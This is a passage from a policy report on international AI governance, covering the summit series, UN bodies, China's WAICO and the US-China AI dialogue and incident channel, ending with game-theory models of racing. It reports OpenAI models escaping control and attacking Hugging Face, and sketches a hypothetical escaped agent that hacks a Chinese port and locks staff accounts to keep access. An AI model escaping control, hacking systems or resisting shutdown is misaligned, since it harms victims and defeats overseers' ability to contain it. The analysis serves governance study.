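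Shared thresholds would have been useful because each company that makes an if-then commitment chooses the condition that triggers it. With a common threshold, governments could have agreed in advance which test results should stop a release. But the statement issued in Paris nine months later contained no thresholds and did not explain why.

Companies made their own promises in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including the main American developers, China's Zhipu AI, and companies from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

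This promise is demanding, but it leaves the companies a lot of discretion. They set the thresholds themselves, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs in 2023, so the summit did not prompt them. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, which suggests that their public commitment to a date influenced them.

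### Paris

France and India chaired the third summit in February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The priorities in the final statement were access to AI, innovation, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. The summit launched a programme to support AI projects in the public interest and welcomed a plan for the International Energy Agency to track how much electricity AI uses. On frontier safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there.

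The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, as ThePrint reported, but their reasons differed. A British spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

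Three more countries signed afterwards, bringing the total to 61, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*.

### New Delhi

The New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was the first in the series held in a developing country. The United States and Britain both endorsed its declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine. They could all endorse it because it required almost nothing of them. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety". Its closest passage to the subject concerns security and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Endorsements later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

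Companies made new promises too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI agreed to share anonymised data about how people use AI at work and to test their models in more languages, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Testing in more languages has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or Swahili. But neither promise could stop the release of a dangerous model, whereas the Seoul commitments could if companies kept them.

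Investors received more attention. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the declaration alongside a "$200 billion boost" in its headline.

### Why the agenda moved

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits as shifting their focus from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world effects. The word "risk" or "risks" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, once in the Paris statement (in a sentence about the integrity of information), and never in the New Delhi declaration.

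The change began before Trump returned to office, so his return can't fully explain it. Leaders at the Seoul summit put innovation and "inclusivity" on the same level as safety while Biden was still president.

Each host also chose topics that suited its own interests. France has Mistral, one of Europe's few frontier developers, and used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. India has a large technology industry and many citizens who could benefit from cheap AI services. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India widened the agenda to include economic growth and social inclusion.

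The summits also spent more time on access to AI as more countries joined. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so they care more about whether they can afford the technology. Access is a reasonable subject for a summit, but no other regular meeting of world leaders took over the summits' original subject, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face five months after the New Delhi summit.

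Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to help shape the programme. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, wants the summit to focus on international law and common rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

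This is a more promising agenda for safety than New Delhi's, but the schedule is slow. Bletchley and Seoul were six months apart, whereas 16 months will pass between New Delhi and Geneva. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 22-fold in that time.

### What outlasted the speeches

The first two summits produced a scientific report, a group of government testing institutes and the companies' safety frameworks, all of which are still in use.

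The report began at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" study led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a British government statement to Parliament. It became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, have nominated experts to advise the writers.

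Negotiators who accept the same summary of the evidence can spend their time deciding how to respond. The report is also one of the few detailed documents on frontier risk that has had both American and Chinese advisers. But it depends heavily on what companies choose to publish, and a yearly report goes out of date quickly. Two shorter updates came out in the autumn of 2025 because waiting for the next edition would have taken too long.

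Government institutes can produce evidence of their own. Leaders in Seoul agreed to form an international network of these institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and the members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since tested models together, partly to find out why two teams can run the same test and get different results. Without common methods, governments would have little reason to trust each other's assessments of a model.

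The institutes have survived a change in political priorities. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but both kept testing models. The British and American study of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026 shows why such institutes are useful, since it gave legislators a measurement of a Chinese model that did not come from one of its competitors. However, China is not a member of the network, and most of the institutes still need a company's consent to examine an unreleased model.

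The safety frameworks have changed the most. They started as voluntary documents, and the Seoul commitments made them expected across the industry. The EU then built its code of practice around similar frameworks, and California's SB 53 required large developers to publish one and follow it. Legislators could have come up with the requirement themselves, but it was easier to require a document that most of the companies had already promised to write. The companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises.

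### The United Nations

The UN's advantage is that nearly every country belongs to it. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. A General Assembly resolution set the terms for both in August 2025.

The UN panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. They summarise the evidence each year but may not tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside their remit. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

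Bengio has co-chaired this panel and led the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two projects could easily duplicate each other, but they have different strengths. The *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on the most capable models and does not need a vote of the General Assembly. The panel covers more subjects, and governments that had no part in Bletchley may trust it more.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on July 6, 2026. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister speaking for about 40 countries, warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), he also asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder"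 process, meaning one in which companies, researchers and campaigners take part alongside governments.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty. This is a fair description of the bodies' powers, but it may be too pessimistic about their influence. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, can't bind anyone either, but governments relied on its first report when they negotiated the climate convention of 1992. They then took another 23 years to reach the Paris Agreement, which would be far too slow for AI.

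#### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose duties on every member. On September 23, 2026, it heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bengio, and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Roytburg reported that Amodei and Altman described AI as a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules. Amodei proposed a sequence of agreements, starting with narrow bans. Altman called for countries to share incident reports quickly, and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would again.

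Bengio said the aim should be AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", which would require developers to provide evidence instead of assurances. Pakistan's foreign minister also wanted humans to keep control, but worried about what richer countries might do in the name of safety.

Delangue's testimony was the most awkward for the other two executives. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but those models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue concluded that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. The episode is good evidence that crude safeguards can hurt defenders, but it does not show that open models make everyone safer overall, because an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

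The Council can act only if none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, uses its veto. That week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At about the same time, his Treasury secretary was proposing to China an arrangement for incident warnings, so the United States seems to object more to global institutions than to every kind of agreement.

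### China's alternative

China has created its own organisation outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and seeks "beneficial, safe and fair" AI.

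The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). DW reported that Belarus, Serbia and Cuba also signed. No major Western democracy signed. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had joined by the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

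China presents WAICO mainly as a way to share the technology. According to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi Jinping called it an answer to "the call of the Global South" at the opening of the conference. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year, so the offer is largely symbolic.

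China's open models are a more substantial attraction, because anyone can download them. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the conference, and argues that China's plans for governing AI would gain little support without such popular models.

It is too early to say whether WAICO will do much. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report on the launch by the European standards project SESEC, says that WAICO was still settling its leadership and internal rules. Magliveras notes that China alone devised the organisation and has so far run the project. But he also thinks bodies like WAICO are more important because the UN has no path to binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced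 in 2023.

If WAICO writes technical standards, its members could adopt different tests and labels from the countries in the network of institutes. A developer would then have to meet both sets of requirements or choose which countries to sell to. The worst result for safety would be two groups of countries that distrust each other's test results.

### Who gains from the meetings?

Critics often say that companies have too much influence over the summits. At Bletchley, executives joined the session on how governments should test their products, and in Seoul companies promised to follow thresholds they would write themselves. Roytburg observes that a few rich companies could most easily meet the safety rules Amodei and Altman want, which involve extensive testing and verification. The testing institutes are a partial remedy, because their staff can check some of what the companies say.

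Poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that they are left out. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley Declaration, and none signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In remarks published by UNECA, its economic commission for Africa, the UN warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The later meetings dealt with attendance but did less about influence. Attending the New Delhi meeting gave a country no say over what OpenAI or Moonshot releases, even though an accident could harm its citizens.

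Some of these countries also suspect that richer ones will use safety as an excuse to withhold technology. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as criticism of American chip controls, and perhaps of rules that would favour a few closed models over open ones.

American officials defend the chip controls mainly as a way to stay ahead of China, so the controls are a poor example of safety being used as a pretext. But the suspicion is understandable, since the November chip rule applies to exports to Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO. Restrictions on open models would affect poorer countries more directly, because many of their companies could not afford to build replacements. If richer governments want support for such restrictions, they will probably have to offer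 cheap access to safer models in return.

The lack of enforcement is harder to remedy. Defenders of the summits argue that shared facts and new institutions are worth having even if nobody can punish a country for breaking its commitments. The Bletchley and Seoul summits support this view, but Paris and New Delhi support it much less because most of what they produced has little to do with frontier risk.

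The events of 2026 also showed the limits of declarations. In Seoul, the leaders of Australia, the United States and nine other governments and institutions said they intended to work together on AI safety, and listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" as one possible step. But the declaration did not make anyone responsible for warning other governments, and two years later Australia learned of the Medicare breach months late.

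## What have the United States and China agreed?

In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Each government described the dialogue and the channel in only three sentences. None of these agreements is legally binding, and neither government has promised the other to limit what its companies build.

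### Geneva and Lima

Xi and President Biden agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and produced no joint text. White House and State Department staff led the American side, and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese side. The American side said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI.

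The two governments cooperated more easily on non-binding resolutions at the UN General Assembly, where less was at stake. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one that July on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States had adopted a similar policy on human control in 2022, so the main change was that China's leader now endorsed the principle too.

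The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while American policy also keeps a human involved in actions critical to "informing" a president's decision and carrying it out. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, as the two leaders promised, but would base it on the false report. Neither government offered a way to check the promise, and it is hard to see how either could without letting the other inspect its nuclear command system.

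Still, this is the only official statement by both countries that rules out a particular use of AI. The AI passages they published in September 2026 don't repeat it.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that he and Xi discussed AI regulation there and agreed to launch talks between their governments. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. In late July, China's foreign ministry was still saying it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to 中国网's *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识* (2026). Officials didn't hold the first exchange until September.

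Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held that exchange on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent described the talks as successful in Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", standard diplomatic language that reveals little about what anyone said.

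Chinese officials counted this as the first dialogue on AI, although the two countries' diplomats had held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), a Chinese state radio report, describes it more fully as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations.

The new mechanism has some advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, whereas the Geneva officials were several ranks lower. But it also makes it harder to follow Thorbecke's recommendation to keep AI safety separate from trade. The trade truce was due to expire on November 10, and the leaders extended it by only two months at the September summit. If it collapses in January, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

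After the New York talks, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's report of the interview, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), adds that officials expected to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later. Bessent hoped they would start to discuss protocols and reach a common view of the main dangers. He mentioned agents that escape control and non-state actors, including those who carry out cyberattacks.

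These dangers are a convenient place to start because neither government has to admit to anything to discuss them. Bessent didn't mention what the two states might do to each other with AI. This omission could cause problems in practice, because the victim of a break-in often can't tell at first whether an escaped AI agent, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service is responsible.

Bessent also said that OpenAI's managers, not a group of agents, were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and that AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted. His remarks make clear whom the US government would blame for an accident at home, but not what it would owe another country if an American agent damaged that country's systems.

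### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The announcement doesn't really contradict their account, because the presidents signed no joint text on AI. Each government published its own list of results.

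The table compares the American wording, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the official English version of the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
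| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

The two governments' accounts are almost the same in substance. They were written separately, but both use the phrases "risks and benefits" and "bilateral communication channel", so the two sides had evidently negotiated the wording. The accounts differ slightly on dates. The American wording would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese account puts it in November, as does the Chinese-language original, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

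According to the White House, Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's list uses the ordinary term for AI in both Chinese and English. Trump justified the new name by saying that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", so he seems to have wanted a more flattering word for the same technology. If so, the American and Chinese lists cover the same systems.

But other people reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human abilities, and no such system was involved in the break-ins of summer 2026. An official who read "SI incidents" that way could conclude that the channel did not yet apply to anything. This is unlikely, because Bessent connected the talks to escaped agents, but a written protocol should define the term so that nobody has to rely on an interview.

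AI is the seventh of eight points on the Chinese list. The list also includes a separate promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the Chinese statement "light on details". The White House also published few details on AI.

### What Trump and Xi said

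That autumn, Trump wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". At the summit, Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Yonhap's *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). A Manila Times report, reposted as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), contrasted Xi's "more measured tone" with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

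American and Chinese policies differ less than the two governments' speeches do. Trump's government already asks to review models before release, while China has not made its guidance on loss of control compulsory. Nearly everyone also accepts the phrase "human control". OpenAI would presumably have endorsed it in June 2026, a month before its models escaped. Xi's words would mean more if China required its developers to show that they could detect an escaped agent and shut it down.

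Chinese leaders have a political reason to like the phrase, since a government that wants to control speech and organisations will want to control AI as well. Their concern about accidents may still be sincere, because an AI agent that ignored its instructions would be a problem for the Communist Party whether or not it harmed anyone else.

By early November Trump had become a little more open to guardrails. When Xi met him in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi repeated the point about control and asked for more "communication and coordination" on AI's safety risks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes no remarks by Trump on AI, but it is a Chinese account, and governments choose which of the other side's remarks to publish.

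### Did the November round take place?

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest description of the talks' purpose. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, but wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models.

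This is a more useful agenda than "risks and benefits" because officials can compare testing methods. Some methods would be easier to share than others. Explaining how to seal off a test environment would give a rival little help in building a stronger model, whereas a good test of hacking ability might help a developer train a model to hack. But talks limited to what happens just before release would miss escapes during earlier testing, like the one at OpenAI.

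Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, at the end of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had presented the meeting as a way to advance the new dialogue, and *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* referred to a dialogue in Shenzhen that would cover testing and alerts. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the leaders holding hands and briefly hugging, along with continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls. According to Xinhua, they agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' relationship. Its account doesn't mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

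There is no public evidence that the November round took place. On November 17, EconoTimes described it as upcoming but gave no date. On November 24, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have published a date, a list of participants or a result by early December.

Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, since Bessent was due to travel there with Trump. They may instead have postponed the round or decided that the presidents' conversation was enough. A quiet meeting would be good news, because specialists often make more progress in private, and a postponement of a few weeks would do little harm. But both governments had announced in writing that the round would take place in November, and letting the month pass without an explanation would be a poor start for an arrangement meant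 to provide prompt communication. The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami in December, which both intend to attend.

In an opinion piece in Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the next round discuss what developers should be required to do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's point about testing, but Bessent proposed that governments exchange good practice rather than discuss developers' obligations.

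### What the incident channel lacks

The public terms of the channel don't set a threshold for reporting, name any staff or require either side to respond. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes found that the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

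The threshold for reporting an incident is difficult to choose. If every case of misbehaviour counted, the United States would have sent China a message about each of the 19 that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Many would presumably have been of no interest to China, and officials might have stopped reading them carefully. If the two governments had copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, the United States probably wouldn't have had to report anything about the attack on Hugging Face. A better test might be whether an agent has entered, or could soon enter, a system in the other country, even if no one has been hurt.

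To warn each other promptly, the governments also need companies to tell them about incidents. No federal law requires an American developer to report an escaped agent to the US government, and a developer may take months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did in the Philadelphia case. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report fairly serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, but that rule is mainly about attacks on an operator's own network and may not cover a developer whose agent attacked someone else's.

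Staffing matters because the officials who lead the talks would struggle to understand an alert. The Treasury has little expertise in escaped AI agents, whereas the Commerce Department tests frontier models and the Department of Homeland Security handles many cyber incidents. In China, the Cyberspace Administration would probably know more than He Lifeng's trade officials. A warning that arrives at night must go to someone who can assess it, translate it and reach the right minister quickly.

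Without a duty to respond, either side can ignore the other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. China was angry and didn't want to treat the incident as a routine accident. Its officials might feel the same way if an American AI system broke into a Chinese company. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, which would also let each side find out whether the other answers.

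The two governments may have settled some of these points in private. They also have good reasons to withhold some information, such as the names of duty officers or the technical details of a secure line. But developers can't report incidents in time unless they know the threshold, so the governments would at least have to publish that or share it with the companies in some other way.

### A hypothetical break-in

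Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills. On a Friday evening the agent escapes and, working through rented servers in Singapore, enters the scheduling system of a container port in eastern China. It copies some records and locks several staff accounts to keep its access, which stops the cranes for two hours. Nobody is hurt. The port's engineers notice on Saturday, and the developer on Monday.

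The table follows the incident and marks what the published terms leave undecided.

| Moment | Decision left open | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday: the port finds the intruder | Can China use the channel to ask whether an American agent is responsible? | Bessent described warnings about a country's own models, not questions from a victim |
| Monday: the developer finds the escape | Must it tell the US government, and how soon? | No federal law requires it |
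| Monday: officials assess the case | Is a two-hour stoppage serious enough? | Neither government has published a threshold |
| Monday night: Washington decides to warn China | Which department sends the message, and to whom? | The Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the armed forces could all claim the job |
| Officials write the message | Do they name the company and explain how the agent got in? | The details would help the port, but also show how an American model hacks |
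| Tuesday: Beijing receives it | Must anyone reply, and by when? | Washington may not know whether the right people have read it |
| Tuesday: the agent is still active | May Chinese officials disable the servers in Singapore themselves? | They could damage other customers' systems and draw in a third country |
| The following weeks | Who checks the American explanation, and who pays for the damage? | China would have to accept the developer's account or demand access to its logs |

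The most dangerous period is probably between Saturday and Monday. Chinese investigators would see a skilled intruder that had chosen an important port and hidden its origin, which looks very much like an American intelligence operation. Nobody in Washington could correct them, because nobody there would know about the escape.

Even after a warning arrived, the investigators would have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose that they begin by thinking an accident and a deliberate operation equally likely. They expect the United States to send a warning after 80% of accidents. They also expect it to send a false one, as cover, in 20% of deliberate operations. When a warning arrives, the probability of a deliberate operation falls from 50% to:

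0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

But if no warning arrives, it rises to 80%, because the investigators expected to hear about an accident.

Now suppose that nobody is obliged to use the channel, so the investigators expect warnings after only 10% of accidents and 2% of deliberate operations. A warning still reduces the probability of a deliberate operation to about 17%. But the investigators will nearly always receive no warning, and in that case the probability hardly changes, at 52%.

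These invented figures illustrate a real choice. A firm duty to warn makes the channel much more informative, but it also makes a government that delays for honest reasons look guilty. The two governments could reduce that problem by allowing a short first message, such as "we are looking into it". They would also need to let the victim ask questions. If China could have asked on Saturday, American officials could have begun calling developers two days earlier.

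A US official might also hesitate to send the warning at all. A state isn't normally responsible under international law for what a private company does, but many lawyers think that it must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm another state. A warning would be written proof that the US government knew. It would be easier for officials to be honest if the two countries agreed not to treat a prompt warning as an admission of fault.

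A Chinese model running in the United States raises a different problem. Moonshot gives away the weights of Kimi K3, so an American start-up could run it as an agent on its own computers and lose control of it. If the agent then attacked a hospital in Texas, Moonshot might never know, but someone who took "its models" literally might still accuse China of failing to warn. The two governments could avoid this by making the country where an agent is running responsible for the alert, instead of the country where a company built it.

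The channel would not help Singapore, whose servers the agent used, or any other country outside it. It would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach.

### The scientists' meetings

Private meetings between American and Chinese experts have produced much more detailed texts than the governments have. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. The people behind them include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first four meetings each ended with a statement:

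- At Ditchley Park in England, in October 2023, participants wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers.
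- In Venice, in September 2024, they called on countries to prepare together for AI emergencies, and asked for research on ways to verify each other's claims about safety.
- In Shanghai, in July 2025, they asked developers to provide assurances of safety before deploying powerful models, and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

The signatories were well placed to pass on these ideas. Those in Beijing included Geoffrey Hinton, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zhipu AI chief executive Zhang Peng. But they signed as individuals, and because they had agreed to attend a meeting about catastrophic risks, they were probably more worried than their colleagues. Their consensus is therefore weak evidence of what either government would accept.

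It is hard to trace a particular policy to these meetings. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two months after the Beijing statement, and Zhang's participation may have made it more willing to do so. Ministers in Seoul also gave models that deceive people or copy themselves as an example of severe risk, but researchers had discussed those dangers for years, and many of the same experts were advising governments directly. China did not sign the ministers' statement. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control, appeared two months after the Shanghai meeting. That is too soon for the meeting to have been the main cause, though the earlier ones may have helped.

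The Venice statement came closest to anticipating the incident channel, two years before the governments announced it, but the break-ins of July 2026 better explain the timing of the announcement. No leading developer is known to have adopted the scientists' one-third rule for safety spending, their clearest demand of companies.

The meetings may have mattered more for keeping people in touch. Officials held no dedicated AI dialogue in the 28 months between the Geneva talks of 2024 and the New York talks of 2026, but the scientists met in Venice and Shanghai. When official talks resumed, each country had experts who already knew their counterparts and had argued with them over specific wording.

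Other private channels are less visible. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had held two unannounced meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and international security since 2019. Because it deals with military questions, it may have contributed to the nuclear statement in Lima, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell. The two institutions published a shared glossary of AI terms in 2024, but their governments still used different names for the new dialogue when they announced it in September 2026.

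## How can talks change what rivals do?

A government can't force a rival to do anything just by talking to it, but talks can change the rival's behaviour in four ways:

- Correcting false beliefs: American officials who wrongly think that China is about to train a much stronger model may urge their own companies to hurry. Better information removes that reason.
- Warning of accidents: a government that knows a break-in was an accident is less likely to retaliate.
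- Spreading technical methods: a developer that wants to contain its AI agents can learn from a competitor that already knows how.
- Creating expectations that are costly to break: a government caught breaking a public promise may lose other countries' trust or give its rival an excuse to retaliate.

Sharing warnings and technical methods can help even if both countries keep racing to build stronger AI. Promises and better information might also persuade them to slow down, but that depends on what each country would gain by racing while the other held back.

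### Two games

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race or to hold back until they can control what they build. The table shows how much one country values each outcome in two games. The games differ only in how much that country values racing while the other holds back.

| Its choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the first game | 3 | 2 |
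| Race, in the second game | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 in the first game and 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2 in the second.

In the first game, holding back is better when 4p is more than p + 2, or when p is above two-thirds. In the second game, racing is always better, because holding back would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible. Now suppose that talks raise each country's trust in the other from 0.5 to 0.7.

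| Trust (p) | Hold back | Race, first game | Race, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The extra trust changes the best choice in the first game but not in the second. Game theorists call the first game a trust dilemma or stag hunt, and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

Raising trust is difficult even in the first game. A country that secretly plans to race still wants its rival to hold back, because racing alone is worth 3 and racing together only 2. So a country would promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise, a problem the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. A promise is more convincing if the country also does something a cheat would avoid, such as letting others check whether it is racing.

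In the second game, talks help only if they change the payoff from racing. Suppose a country loses k, perhaps through sanctions, if it promises not to race and then races alone. Holding back is then better when p is above 2 / (1 + k). If k is 1 or less, no amount of trust makes holding back better. If k is 2, the second game becomes the same as the first.

The same formula applies if each country faces an expected loss of k whenever at least one of them races, for example because an AI accident could harm everyone. If the chance of disaster is 15%, each country would have to lose about 13 units in the disaster for k to reach 2. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore persuade a country to hold back when reassurance about its rival can't.

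### Which game describes AI?

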